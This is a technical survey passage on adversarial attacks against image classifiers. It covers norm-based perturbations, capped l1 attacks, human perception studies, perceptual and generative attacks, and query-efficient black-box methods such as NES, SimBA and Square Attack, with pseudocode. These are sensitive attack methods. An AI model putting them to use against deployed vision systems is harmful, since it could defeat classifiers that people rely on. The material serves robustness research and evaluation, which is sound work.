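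With more than two classes, each rival class has its own margin and weight vector, and the nearest rival can depend on the norm. For example, two rivals might both have a margin of 0.9, one with w = (1, 1, 1, 1) and the other with w = (2, 0, 0, 0). Under l∞ the first is nearer, at a distance of 0.225 compared with 0.45. Under l1 the second is nearer, at 0.45 compared with 0.9. Under l2 both are at 0.45.

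### A four-pixel example

As an example, suppose an image has four grey pixels, with w = (4, 2, 2, 1) and a margin of 0.9. The l1 norm of w is 9, its l2 norm is 5, and its l∞ norm is 4. The minimum distances are therefore 0.9/9 = 0.1 under l∞, 0.9/5 = 0.18 under l2 and 0.9/4 = 0.225 under l1. All the weights are positive, so the attacker subtracts the following amounts from the pixels.

| Norm minimised | Amounts subtracted | l0 | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
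|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| l2 | (0.144, 0.072, 0.072, 0.036) | 4 | 0.324 | 0.18 | 0.144 |
| l1 | (0.225, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

Each perturbation lowers the margin by exactly 0.9, which moves the input onto the boundary. For the l2 solution, for instance, 4 × 0.144 + 2 × 0.072 + 2 × 0.072 + 1 × 0.036 = 0.9. Any further step in the same direction changes the label. Each row has the smallest value in the column for the norm it minimises, but a larger value than another row in some other column.

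These answers assume that the pixels are bright enough to lose the amounts in the table. If the first pixel is 0.1 and the others are at least 0.3, the l1 attacker can take only 0.1 from the first pixel, which lowers the margin by 0.4. To remove the remaining 0.5, the attacker takes 0.25 from a pixel with weight 2. The perturbation now changes two pixels, and its l1 norm rises from 0.225 to 0.35. Splitting the 0.25 between the two pixels of weight 2 would give the same norm, so the l1 solution is no longer unique. The smallest l2 norm rises only from 0.18 to 0.194, and the l∞ solution doesn't change because it takes exactly 0.1 from the first pixel.

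In Croce and Hein's general rule for l1, the attacker moves coordinates to the end of their valid range in order of absolute weight, largest first, until the budget runs out. If pixel values are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, their formula gives an average of about 25 changed coordinates for the CIFAR-10 budget of 12, which is under 1% of the image. Earlier l1 attacks found the nearest point in the l1 ball and then clipped it to the valid range, which left part of the budget unused. When Croce and Hein used the exact nearest point that satisfies both limits, the attacks improved in almost every case.

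The example shows that whether δ is spread out or concentrated depends largely on the norm. If the weights were (1, 8, 3, 5), the l∞ solution would still change all four pixels by the same amount, and the l1 solution would still change only one, now the second. The classifier determines which pixel changes under l1, and only the direction of each pixel's change and their shared size under l∞. Only the l2 solution reflects the relative sizes of all the weights. A mask of important pixels based on the size of δ would therefore contain all four pixels under l∞ but only one under l1, for the same classifier and image.

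### Where the linear picture fails

A deep network's margin is not linear, and Scionis and colleagues note that the minimum-norm problem then has no closed-form solution. An attacker can still replace w with the gradient of the margin at x, but Zhao presents this only as a first-order approximation. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs unchanged. Such a network is linear within each of many regions, so the formula is exact if the whole ball of radius r lies inside one region. Adversarial perturbations usually cross many regions, and the linear weights change from one to the next.

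In the four-pixel example, suppose that all the pixels are bright enough but the weight of the first drops from 4 to 1 once it has been darkened by 0.1. The l1 attacker should then stop changing the first pixel and darken the second by 0.25, for a total l1 norm of 0.35. This is the same perturbation as before, but it is now spread over two pixels because of the classifier rather than the valid range. Weights can also change sign as the perturbation grows. An l∞ attacker may then do best to stop changing a coordinate before using its full allowance, so the perturbation no longer has the same size everywhere.

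Part of the formula still gives a guarantee if each margin against a rival class changes by at most L per unit of distance in the chosen norm. An image whose smallest margin is m then keeps its label under every perturbation smaller than m/L. For a linear margin, L equals ‖w‖_q and the guarantee is exact. For deep networks, Zhao warns that an L that holds for all images is often much too large, which makes the guaranteed distance much too small.

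Croce and Hein tested a different consequence of linearity. If a linear margin is positive at two points, it is positive everywhere on the line between them. A linear classifier that resists every perturbation in either the l1 ball or the l∞ ball therefore also resists every weighted average of such perturbations. For the CIFAR-10 budgets, these averages include every perturbation with an l2 norm of up to 0.61, which is more than the customary 0.5. Without linearity, the guarantee covers only l2 norms up to 0.22. Croce and Hein conjectured that deep networks would behave approximately like linear classifiers in this respect. Using only l1 and l∞ perturbations, they trained the network that had scored 7.7% under the l1 attack for three more passes through the data. Its accuracy under the l2 attack rose to 68.1%. Four other methods that trained on all three norms reached 67.0% to 68.4%.

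This result fits the conjecture, but it is weak evidence about ordinary networks. The network had already scored 59.8% under the l2 attack before the extra training. Adversarial training also seems to make networks smoother. When Croce and colleagues measured how sharply the outputs of several CIFAR-10 networks could change near an image, the ordinarily trained one was the least smooth, so the linear picture may describe defended networks better than undefended ones.

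### Capping the change to each coordinate

If the norm determines the shape of δ in deep networks too, then adding a second limit should change the shape a great deal without making the attack much less successful. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do l1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, provide a test of this. They kept a total l1 budget B and added a cap c on the change to any one coordinate, so that δ had to satisfy

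‖δ‖₁ ≤ B, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

With c = 1 the cap has no effect, because no coordinate can move by more than 1 anyway. They then lowered the cap in six steps, from 64/255 to 2/255.

The three attacks they used, APGD-L1, SLIDE and FMN-L1 (an l1 version of Pintor's attack), all follow gradients. The study therefore shows which perturbations exist, but not how many queries a black-box attacker would need to find them. During the search, Shirian and colleagues repeatedly replaced δ with the nearest perturbation that satisfied all three conditions. They shrank every entry by the same amount, setting the smallest entries to zero, and then clipped any entry that exceeded its limit to that limit. They adjusted the amount of shrinkage until the total fitted the budget.

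They attacked six networks with ordinary training, two each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. The main budgets were 4 for the small images and 20 for ImageNet, well below the usual 12 and 255. For each of the 18 combinations of network and attack, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped success rate. A cap of 32/255 or less was enough in all 18. At these caps, the median combination kept 97% of its uncapped success rate.

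Shirian and colleagues measured how far a perturbation spreads by its effective support, the square of its l1 norm divided by the square of its l2 norm. It equals k when k coordinates change by the same amount and the rest stay fixed. In the four-pixel example, it is 4 for the l∞ solution, 3.24 for l2 and 1 for l1. Across the 18 combinations, the selected caps lowered the largest coordinate change by a median of 80% and nearly tripled the effective support. Five of the results follow.

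| Network and dataset | Attack | Selected cap | Success without cap | Success with cap | Increase in effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | APGD-L1 | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.7% | 146% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | APGD-L1 | 2/255 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 1,032% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | APGD-L1 | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% | 743% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | FMN-L1 | 8/255 | 89.7% | 88.8% | 240% |
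| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | APGD-L1 | 4/255 | 63.5% | 67.3% | 649% |

Shirian and colleagues tested whether capped attacks look less concentrated only because they use less of their budget. For each successful capped perturbation, they ran the uncapped attack on the same image with exactly the same total change. For APGD-L1 on ResNet-50, the median effective support was 1,770 with the cap and 215 without it, and the largest coordinate change was 0.016 with the cap and 0.457 without it. The uncapped attack still succeeded on 97% of these images. Because the image, the network and the total change were the same in both runs, the difference in shape must come from the limits and the search.

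The l1 budget still kept the capped perturbations fairly concentrated. An effective support of 1,770 is about 1% of the coordinates in an ImageNet image. On CIFAR-10, the 5% of coordinates that changed most accounted for almost 99% of the total change in a typical capped perturbation.

Even without a cap, the perturbations were more spread out than a linear approximation predicts. On CIFAR-10, the uncapped APGD-L1 perturbations in the matched comparison had a median effective support of 37, whereas a single linear step with a budget of 4 would change about nine coordinates of an image with uniformly distributed pixel values. Changing weights inside the network could explain this, but so could the attack itself, which starts by changing a fifth of all coordinates and gradually narrows the selection.

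Clipping a finished perturbation worked much less well than searching within the cap. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Shirian and colleagues ran the uncapped attacks and then reduced every change larger than 16/255 to that value. APGD-L1's success rate was 47% after clipping, compared with 92% for a search that respected the cap throughout. For FMN-L1, the success rates were 4% and 92%. FMN-L1 probably lost more because, as a minimum-norm attack, it tends to stop just past the decision boundary. The largest changes were essential to those perturbations, but the same images usually had other adversarial perturbations that did not need such large changes.

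Comparing success rates with and without the cap can understate how much the cap limits an attack. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so a perfect attack would never succeed more often with the cap. Yet APGD-L1 on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255, so the uncapped search must have missed many solutions. The selected cap of 4/255 kept 106% of the uncapped success rate in the official comparison, but only 85% of the 78.8%. On ResNet-50, a similar gap shrank from 4 percentage points to 2 when Shirian and colleagues ran the search five times. The uncapped baseline was stronger on CIFAR-10, where APGD-L1 succeeded on 96.2% of a fixed set of images and a standard ensemble of l1 attacks succeeded on 98.5%.

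Results varied more among networks with adversarial training. Shirian and colleagues tested four of them with APGD-L1 and SLIDE. Against a network trained on l1 perturbations, APGD-L1 succeeded on only 8.7% of images, and it kept 97% of that success with a cap of 32/255. Against two networks trained on l∞ perturbations, APGD-L1 lost more than 5% of its success under every cap they tried. This would be expected if training on small changes everywhere leaves a network vulnerable mainly to large changes in a few places. SLIDE kept its full success on one of these networks with a cap of 4/255, but it fooled that network on only 6% of images, while APGD-L1 fooled it on 21%. The classifier can therefore affect how concentrated a successful perturbation has to be, although the norm has the larger effect on ordinary networks.

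Shirian and colleagues also compared the original and attacked ImageNet pictures using LPIPS and DISTS, two distance measures computed from neural networks' internal features and meant to match human judgements of similarity better than lp norms do. On ResNet-50, the selected cap lowered the median LPIPS distance by 68% for APGD-L1, 38% for FMN-L1 and 26% for SLIDE. The DISTS distance fell by 62%, 32% and 18%, respectively. Both distances also fell when the comparison included only images on which an attack succeeded both with and without the cap, so a change in which images counted as successes doesn't explain the improvement. Shirian and colleagues did not test human observers and do not claim that people would fail to notice the capped perturbations.

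## Whether a small norm means an unnoticed change

Researchers use a norm budget as a proxy for properties that are harder to measure. They usually want the change to be invisible. They also need the true label to stay the same, since otherwise the classifier's new answer might be correct. In a security test, the budget should also match the changes a real attacker could make. An lp norm can fail on all three counts because it depends only on how much each coordinate changes, not on the pattern the changes form.

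### Whether people can see the change

Suppose the left half of a 32 × 32 colour picture is black and the right half is white. Moving the edge by one pixel changes 96 coordinates by 1, so the perturbation has an l∞ norm of 1, an l2 norm of 9.8 and an l1 norm of 96. The shift is barely visible, but it exceeds all the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about one-pixel shifts of most images.

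Small shifts and rotations can also fool classifiers. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives two examples from earlier work, in which a network classified a slightly moved dog as a cat and a slightly moved horse as a truck. In each image, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 coordinates changed, and the l2 norm of the change was at least 15.83. An attack restricted to a small lp ball would not find these images.

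Even among perturbations made by ordinary attacks, the one with the smaller norm can look worse. Quan (2020), in *Exploiting Human Perception for Adversarial Attacks*, compared two black-box attacks on a photograph of a squirrel. The mean squared change was 0.00028 for GenAttack and 0.00078 for Boundary Attack, so Boundary Attack's l2 norm was about 1.7 times as large. But only GenAttack visibly discoloured the squirrel's neck.

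Quan also showed 165 people 20 original photographs and 800 attacked versions, mixed together and one at a time, and asked whether someone had altered each image to fool an AI system. When both attacks minimised the l2 norm, GenAttack reached much smaller norms than Boundary Attack, but people flagged the two sets of images about equally often. Within a single attack, reducing the norm generally made the images less suspicious. After 50,000 iterations of Boundary Attack, people could hardly tell its images from the originals. The norm therefore seems more useful for following one attack's progress than for comparing attacks, although only five people judged each image.

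Whether people notice a change also depends on how they view the image. Quan's participants saw the altered image without the original beside it, which made differences harder to find. Gilmer and colleagues note that visibility depends on how long observers have to look and whether they are motivated to search for differences, so no single value of ε can mark the limit of human vision.

### Whether the true label stays the same

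Sharif and colleagues tested whether a small norm preserves the label by asking 399 people to classify images in three online studies, one for each norm. In each study, one group saw original images, and another saw adversarial images designed to mislead only the network. A third saw images altered to mislead both people and the network, at about the same distance from the originals. Each participant sorted 25 images into ten classes.

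For the l0 study, a member of the team edited 75 MNIST digits by hand, changing an average of 4.48% of the pixels (about 35), compared with 4.90% for an existing attack. For the l2 and l∞ studies, the researchers used 100 CIFAR-10 photographs and fixed the size of the perturbation. They then steered the search towards images with high or low SSIM, a similarity score based on local structure, to make the "ordinary" and "misleading" versions.

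| Norm and size of change | Correct on originals | Correct on ordinary adversarial images | Correct on misleading images |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0, 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l∞, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The digit result is the clearest, because people were almost as confident about the misleading digits as about the originals (4.19 against 4.47 on a five-point scale). They evidently saw a different digit rather than a spoiled one. Their confidence fell to about 3 on the misleading photographs, which suggests that many of these were hard to recognise. The photograph studies also used large perturbations, with an l2 norm of 6 (twelve times the usual CIFAR-10 budget) and an l∞ norm of 0.1 (about three times the usual budget). Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people, though such limits would also stop some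 attacks from fooling the network.

If a perturbation changes the true label of an image, an evaluation that still uses the original label can be wrong in two ways. Suppose the perturbation turns a 3 into a 5. If the classifier answers "5", a non-targeted attack counts as successful although the classifier is right. If the classifier still answers "3", it counts as robust although it is wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied the second case in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* and called such inputs invariance adversarial examples.

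To make the altered digits, the researchers took an MNIST digit, searched for the closest training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards that image within a norm limit. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label. Automatic l0 attacks succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, with an average of 25.9 pixels changed. The l∞ attacks succeeded on 21% of digits with a limit of 0.3 and 37% with a limit of 0.4. When one of the researchers edited digits by hand within the 0.4 limit, 88% of the attacks succeeded. That limit lets an editor brighten a black background to 0.4 and darken a white stroke to 0.6, which is enough to fade one digit and draw another.

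Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network from 2019 that had a proven accuracy of at least 87% on the MNIST test set under any l∞ perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples for that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time (their introduction gives 60%). On the hand-made examples, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it counted the original label as the right answer even for images whose true label had changed.

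Networks that were more robust to lp perturbations did worse on these examples. Among the l∞ examples at 0.4 that had changed the human label, an undefended network's output matched the new human label on 51%, while that of a defended model called Binary-ABS matched on 8%. Even training against l∞ perturbations smaller than 0.1 made networks more likely to miss a real change of digit. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that networks could learn this behaviour because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, which leaves few training images that would expose the error, and because crude features such as the number of bright pixels predict the class surprisingly well.

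These results are about MNIST networks from 2017 to 2019. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved robustness to large perturbations. The customary CIFAR-10 budgets are well below the distances at which researchers have shown that labels can change. Tramèr and colleagues cite work that changed images from one CIFAR-10 class to another within an l∞ limit of 32/255, four times the customary budget. They also replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using an l2 perturbation of 19, compared with a customary budget of 2. Random noise of the same norm was imperceptible. A smaller object would need a smaller perturbation, so a budget that is safe for most photographs may not be safe for all.

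Choosing a better distance cannot completely solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. If the distance is not aligned at some image, and the nearest image of another class is at distance r, then some image of the same class lies farther away than r. A classifier that resists changes only up to r can still misclassify the farther image, while one that resists changes beyond r must misclassify the nearer one. Constructing a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had such a distance and one labelled example of each class could classify a new image by finding the nearest example.

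### Whether an attacker could make the change

An lp budget excludes many changes that are easy for real attackers. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who illegally streams a boxing match and wants to avoid an automatic copyright detector. Viewers must still be able to follow the match, but they will tolerate cropping or a large added border. A spammer can compose an entirely new image, so there is no original from which to measure δ. Someone who wants to stop a car from recognising a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, without knowing anything about machine learning.

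The budget can also allow changes that the attacker cannot make. A change to a few features of a malicious program has a small l0 norm, but it may stop the program from working. Software that produces exact pixel values may be useless to an attacker who can only put a sticker on an object that a camera will photograph.

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would need the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. A subtler change might help the attacker avoid detection for longer, but if no subtle change worked, the attacker could use an obvious one or start from a different image. An attacker free to choose the starting image might not need a perturbation at all. If a classifier gets 5% of ordinary images wrong, an attacker who submits random ones will find an error after 20 queries on average.

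Gilmer and colleagues also tested attacks that had to preserve only the image's content. The best-defended MNIST network of the time had withstood many attempts to break it within its l∞ limit of 0.3, but its accuracy fell to zero when the researchers freely altered background pixels away from the digit. Another attack, which used no knowledge of the network's parameters or training data, drew a randomly oriented line across the image and needed a median of six queries to find an error. The digits remained readable in both cases, but the changes were so large in every lp norm that a ball big enough to contain them would also contain images of other digits.

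### The case for keeping lp balls

Despite these failures, an lp limit is useful because anyone can check it by subtracting one image from the other. It defines exactly which perturbations are allowed, so researchers can compare attacks on equal terms and sometimes prove that no allowed perturbation succeeds. Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended this as an easily evaluated toy problem and hoped its solutions would carry over to harder ones.

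The ball also gives labels to images that nobody has inspected, because if a person has labelled x and the budget is small enough, every image in the ball has the same label. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, judges norms by how well they support this step and prefers l∞. Leaving out the 1s, which often resemble 7s, he found a 7 and a 9 in MNIST with an l1 distance of 19.9 and an l2 distance of 3.21. Adding uniform noise to a digit could move it farther than that under either norm without changing its class. The l∞ distance between the same 7 and 9 was 0.996, so a moderate l∞ limit would exclude each from the ball around the other. Deliberate editing can still change a digit's class within such a limit, as the hand-made digits at 0.4 show.

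The strongest argument for a budget that preserves the label is that an error inside the ball is still an error. A classifier that changes its answer after a change of 4/255 per coordinate has a fault, even if no real attacker would exploit it and other invisible changes lie outside the ball. But a classifier that withstands every perturbation in the ball may still fail after a one-pixel shift. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues observed that the best lp defences did not seem to protect against other kinds of attack. Croce and Hein later found that robustness can transfer between norms, but their result doesn't cover shifts, crops or added lines.

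### Distances based on perception

A researcher can keep the distance limit but replace the lp norm with a measure closer to human judgement. The structural similarity index (SSIM) was an early choice, but Sharif and colleagues found that it can also rate similar-looking images as far apart and different images as close. A slightly rotated image of a horse scored only 0.36 against the original, where 1 means identical. Two portraits with different people's faces scored 0.95, higher than the 0.87 for a portrait and a noisy copy of itself.

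Shirian and colleagues used the network-based distances LPIPS and DISTS to compare finished attacks. An attacker can also minimise such a distance during the search. Li and Chen (2020), in *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks*, did this for an attacker who sees scores. They minimised

max(0, m(x + δ)) + λ · d(x, x + δ),

where m is the margin, d is LPIPS or 1 − SSIM, and λ sets the weight of the distortion. They also kept an l∞ limit. Each pixel had a probability for every allowed amount of change. The attack drew a random perturbation, changed about 1% of the best one found so far, and adjusted the probabilities according to whether the sum fell. The attacker can compute d without querying the classifier or knowing the gradient of d.

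Li and Chen tested different weights on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Lower SSIM and LPIPS distances mean less distortion.

| Weight on 1 − SSIM | Success rate | 1 − SSIM | LPIPS | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.091 | 0.099 | 356 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.076 | 0.081 | 401 |
| 100 | 97.4% | 0.036 | 0.051 | 1,395 |
| 200 | 92.2% | 0.025 | 0.040 | 2,534 |
| Dynamic | 100% | 0.009 | 0.009 | 7,678 |

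The dynamic setting reduced both distances by about 90% but used more than 20 times as many queries as the attack with no distortion term. When Li and Chen minimised LPIPS with a dynamic weight instead, LPIPS fell further, to 0.005, but 1 − SSIM rose to 0.015. An attack therefore tends to look best on the measure it minimises, and a fair comparison needs a different measure or human observers.

Quan used a simpler distance in attacks that use only the model's output labels. People notice changes in smooth areas more than at edges or in textures, so Quan multiplied each pixel's change by 1 in smooth areas, 0.3 at edges and 0.5 in textures before squaring it. A change in a smooth area then counts about 11 times as much as the same change at an edge. Twenty-one volunteers compared the images that targeted attacks had produced from 20 originals after 20,000 queries. They judged the weighted version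 closer to the original in 52.1% of answers and the ordinary l2 version closer in 16.9%, and could not decide in the rest. Once the weights are fixed, Quan's distance is a weighted l2 norm, so it is almost as easy to check as the ordinary l2 norm.

A limit on LPIPS, a distance computed by a neural network, is harder to work with than an l∞ limit. An attacker can return to an l∞ ball by clipping each coordinate, but no such simple formula brings an image back within an LPIPS limit. A proof of robustness would have to account for the LPIPS network as well as the classifier. That network may also have adversarial examples, and minimising LPIPS can lead an attack to them. A small LPIPS distance is therefore probably better evidence of similarity when the attack did not use LPIPS in its search.

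### Generated images with no lp limit

Other attacks drop the pixel limit and rely on a generative model to keep the image natural. Recent ones use diffusion models, which make an image by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) first convert a photograph into a noisy internal representation from which the model can reconstruct it. At each step of the reconstruction, they query the classifier and slightly alter the representation to favour a wrong class. They limit the size of each alteration but not the final change to the pixels.

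With 720 queries per image, this attack reduced the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for the strongest attack that relied on surrogate models. This attack's images also had a better FID, which measures how much the statistics of two sets of images differ (59.6 against 72.0, where lower is better). The surrogate attacks made no queries to the classifier under attack, so part of the advantage comes from having more access.

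In a stronger version, Chen and colleagues also steer the diffusion model towards the runner-up class. This lowered accuracy by a further 4.1 to 15.3 percentage points, depending on the underlying attack, but they warn that it can add features of the other class. If a cat gains enough features of a fox, "fox" may be the correct label. Their alternative makes a small change to the text representation that guides the reconstruction. With up to 60 queries per step for the main attack, it reduced accuracy by 5.9 to 24.6 points and raised FID by at most 0.7. However, FID describes a whole set of images, so some pictures may no longer match their original labels even when FID is good.

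Some attacks have no original photograph. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) uses a diffusion model to generate an image of a requested class, with or without a reference photograph, while a classifier's gradients push the image towards a chosen wrong answer. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 51.2% of the images on average also fooled other networks, compared with 23.8% for a standard attack with an lp limit. The paper treats the requested class as the true label, so it counts an image as adversarial even if the push has turned it into a picture of the wrong class. A person would have to look at the image to correct that label.

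Generated images also make it harder to establish the cause of an error. The classifier may be less accurate on synthetic images in general, so a fair test also needs to measure its accuracy on non-adversarial images from the same generator. If there was no original image, there is no δ, so a reader can't check its size or use its largest entries to look for the important pixels.

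## Finding the perturbation from class scores

An attacker who receives class scores can compute any image's margin with one query, but computing the margin's gradient exactly requires the network's parameters. The attacker can estimate the gradient from differences between scores, or use random search, which changes the image at random and keeps the changes that lower the margin. Most early work estimated the gradient, but random search has needed fewer queries in most recent comparisons.

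### Measuring one coordinate at a time

The slope of the margin m along coordinate i is approximately

[m(x + h·eᵢ) − m(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where h is a small number and eᵢ is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. If raising a pixel by 0.01 gives a margin of 0.904 and lowering it by 0.01 gives 0.896, the slope is about 0.008/0.02 = 0.4.

This formula, called a central difference, takes two queries per coordinate. A full gradient for a 224 × 224 colour image takes 301,056 queries, and the attacker needs a new gradient after every step. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) did the same calculation in *ZOO* for a network that accepts 299 × 299 images and got 536,406 queries. They give the time per query as tens of milliseconds. Even at 10 milliseconds, one gradient would take an hour and a half, and an attack may need hundreds of steps.

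Their attack, ZOO, is named after zeroth-order optimisation, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives. ZOO measures the slopes of a small batch of coordinates, changes those coordinates, and then moves on to another batch. It also searches over fewer variables than the image has coordinates, and it samples the pixels that seem most important first. Chen and colleagues report that ZOO performed about as well as the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack.

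According to Ilyas and colleagues, targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier still took on the order of millions of queries with the methods available before 2018. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2019) later cut ZOO's average query count by at least 93% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a shorter code, to reduce the number of variables in the search.

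### Measuring random directions

Ilyas and colleagues changed all the coordinates at once. Their attack, usually called NES after the "natural evolution strategies" it borrows from, draws n random directions u₁, …, uₙ, each a list of d independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The gradient estimate is

g = (1/n) · Σ [m(x + σuᵢ) − m(x − σuᵢ)] / 2σ · uᵢ,

where σ is a small step size. Each term measures the slope along one random direction and then multiplies the direction by that slope. A direction that raises the margin gets a positive weight and one that lowers it gets a negative weight.

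For a linear margin with weights w, the measured slope along u is exactly w·u, so each term equals (w·u)u. Its jth entry is the sum of w_k·u_k·u_j over all k. The average of u_k·u_j is 1 when k = j and 0 otherwise, so the jth entry averages to w_j. The estimate therefore equals the true gradient on average, which means it is unbiased.

For a curved margin, the average of g is the gradient of a smoothed margin, the mean of m over Gaussian noise of size σ around x. Ilyas and colleagues derive the method from this smoothed function, first obtaining a one-query version, m(x + σu)·u/σ, which has the same average as g but is much noisier. With a margin of 4 and σ = 0.001, each term is roughly 4,000u, and the attacker would need to average an enormous number of terms before these vectors cancelled out. Querying x + σu and x − σu in pairs and subtracting one margin from the other removes the 4.

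Even with pairs, the error grows with the number of coordinates. For a linear margin, the expected squared error is

E‖g − w‖₂² = (d + 1)/n · ‖w‖₂².

With n = 50 pairs and d = 150,528, the error is typically about 55 times as long as the gradient. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient is approximately 1/√(1 + (d + 1)/n). It would be 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a perpendicular one.

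| Pairs of queries | Total queries | Alignment | Angle to the true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.018 | 89.0° |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.058 | 86.7° |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.18 | 79.7° |
| 50,176 | 100,352 | 0.50 | 60° |

### Why a poor estimate still helps

An attacker only needs to find a change that lowers the margin enough, so the gradient estimate does not have to be accurate. NES attacks with an l∞ budget use only the sign of each entry of g. Each step moves every pixel by a fixed amount η in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry in g, then clips the result so that no pixel is more than ε from its original value.

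In the earlier linear example, with every weight at ±0.1 and ε = 0.01, the correct signs lower the margin of a 224 × 224 image by about 150. An estimate from 50 pairs gets only about 50.7% of the signs right, but the image has so many pixels that this slight majority lowers the margin by about 2.2, enough to change the label if the margin was 2. Random signs would typically move the margin by only 0.4, and would be as likely to raise it as to lower it.

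In the same example, measuring 50 random coordinates would also give an average alignment of about 0.018 if the gradient is spread evenly over the image. But moving those 50 pixels by 0.01 would lower the margin by only 0.05. Random directions give a little information about every pixel, and an l∞ budget lets the attacker use all of it. This probably partly explains why Ilyas and colleagues report needing two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than ZOO. ZOO also had a harder task, because the Carlini–Wagner method tries to make the perturbation small, while NES only has to stay within a fixed budget.

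Repeating the step with new directions helps further. The errors differ from one step to the next and partly cancel, while the small correct part of each step adds up as long as the gradient doesn't change much.

### Using what is already known about gradients

Attackers can use fewer queries by relying on priors, which are assumptions about what the gradient probably looks like. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) explains that the Bandit attack of 2019 uses two priors. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, and so do successive steps of the same attack.

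An attacker can use the similarity between neighbours by giving every pixel in a 4 × 4 block the same random number. A 224 × 224 colour image then has 9,408 variables instead of 150,528. Within this smaller set of perturbations, 50 pairs give an alignment of 0.073, four times the previous figure. However, perturbations made of uniform blocks cannot reproduce the gradient's variation within each block. The method saves queries only because neighbouring entries of real gradients are related. If they were unrelated, averaging over blocks would reduce the gradient to a quarter of its length, which would exactly cancel the fourfold gain.

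Restricting the search to low frequencies, meaning patterns that vary slowly across the image, works for the same reason. Reusing earlier estimates helps in a different way, by increasing the number of pairs that contribute to each step. If the gradient stayed constant over ten steps of 50 pairs each, averaging the ten estimates would be as good as using 500 pairs in one step.

### The random-search loop

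Random search works without estimating a gradient. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016), an early example, began by strongly changing one randomly chosen pixel. On low-resolution images, a few attempts were often enough to change the label, while high-resolution images needed a random set of around 50 pixels. These changes could push pixels outside their normal range. An improved version tested nearby pixels in each round and kept those that most reduced the original class's score, the only score it needed.

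Most later methods share this loop:

```
best = a starting image within the budget
lowest = margin(best)                    # one query

while lowest >= 0 and queries remain:
    candidate = random_change(best)      # stays within the budget
    new = margin(candidate)              # one query
    if new < lowest:
        best = candidate
        lowest = new

return best
```

Fu and colleagues use a loop of this kind to describe score-based attacks in general. They let the step that produces the candidate make its own queries, so it could also estimate a gradient. In a pure random search, the main design choice is how to draw the random changes.

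**SimBA**, published in 2019, keeps the l2 norm small. It starts from a list of perpendicular directions, such as the individual coordinates. At each step it picks an unused direction, moves the image a fixed distance s along it, and keeps the change if the score of the original class falls. If the score doesn't fall, it tries the same distance in the opposite direction. If neither change lowers the score, it leaves the image as it was and picks another direction.

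Because the directions are perpendicular and the attack uses each at most once, K accepted changes give an l2 norm of s√K. With s = 0.2, 100 accepted changes give a norm of 2, the usual ImageNet budget. If the score is linear, one of the two signs helps whenever the weight is nonzero, so each direction takes 1.5 queries on average. SimBA can also use smooth wave patterns instead of single pixels, which applies the low-frequency prior.

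**Square Attack**, from 2020, has versions for l∞ and l2. The l∞ version starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, choosing +ε or −ε at random for each colour channel of each stripe. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose the size of a square from a schedule and its position at random.
2. For each colour channel, set the perturbation throughout the square to +ε or −ε.
3. Clip the pixels to the valid range and query the classifier.
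4. Keep the new square if the margin falls.

The attack keeps the perturbation at the edge of the l∞ ball because the best perturbation for a linear margin lies there, except at pixels that reach black or white first. It therefore considers only two values per coordinate and doesn't use queries to test intermediate ones. As a result, the perturbation uses the full l∞ budget even when a smaller perturbation would have worked, so its norm is a poor estimate of the distance to the decision boundary.

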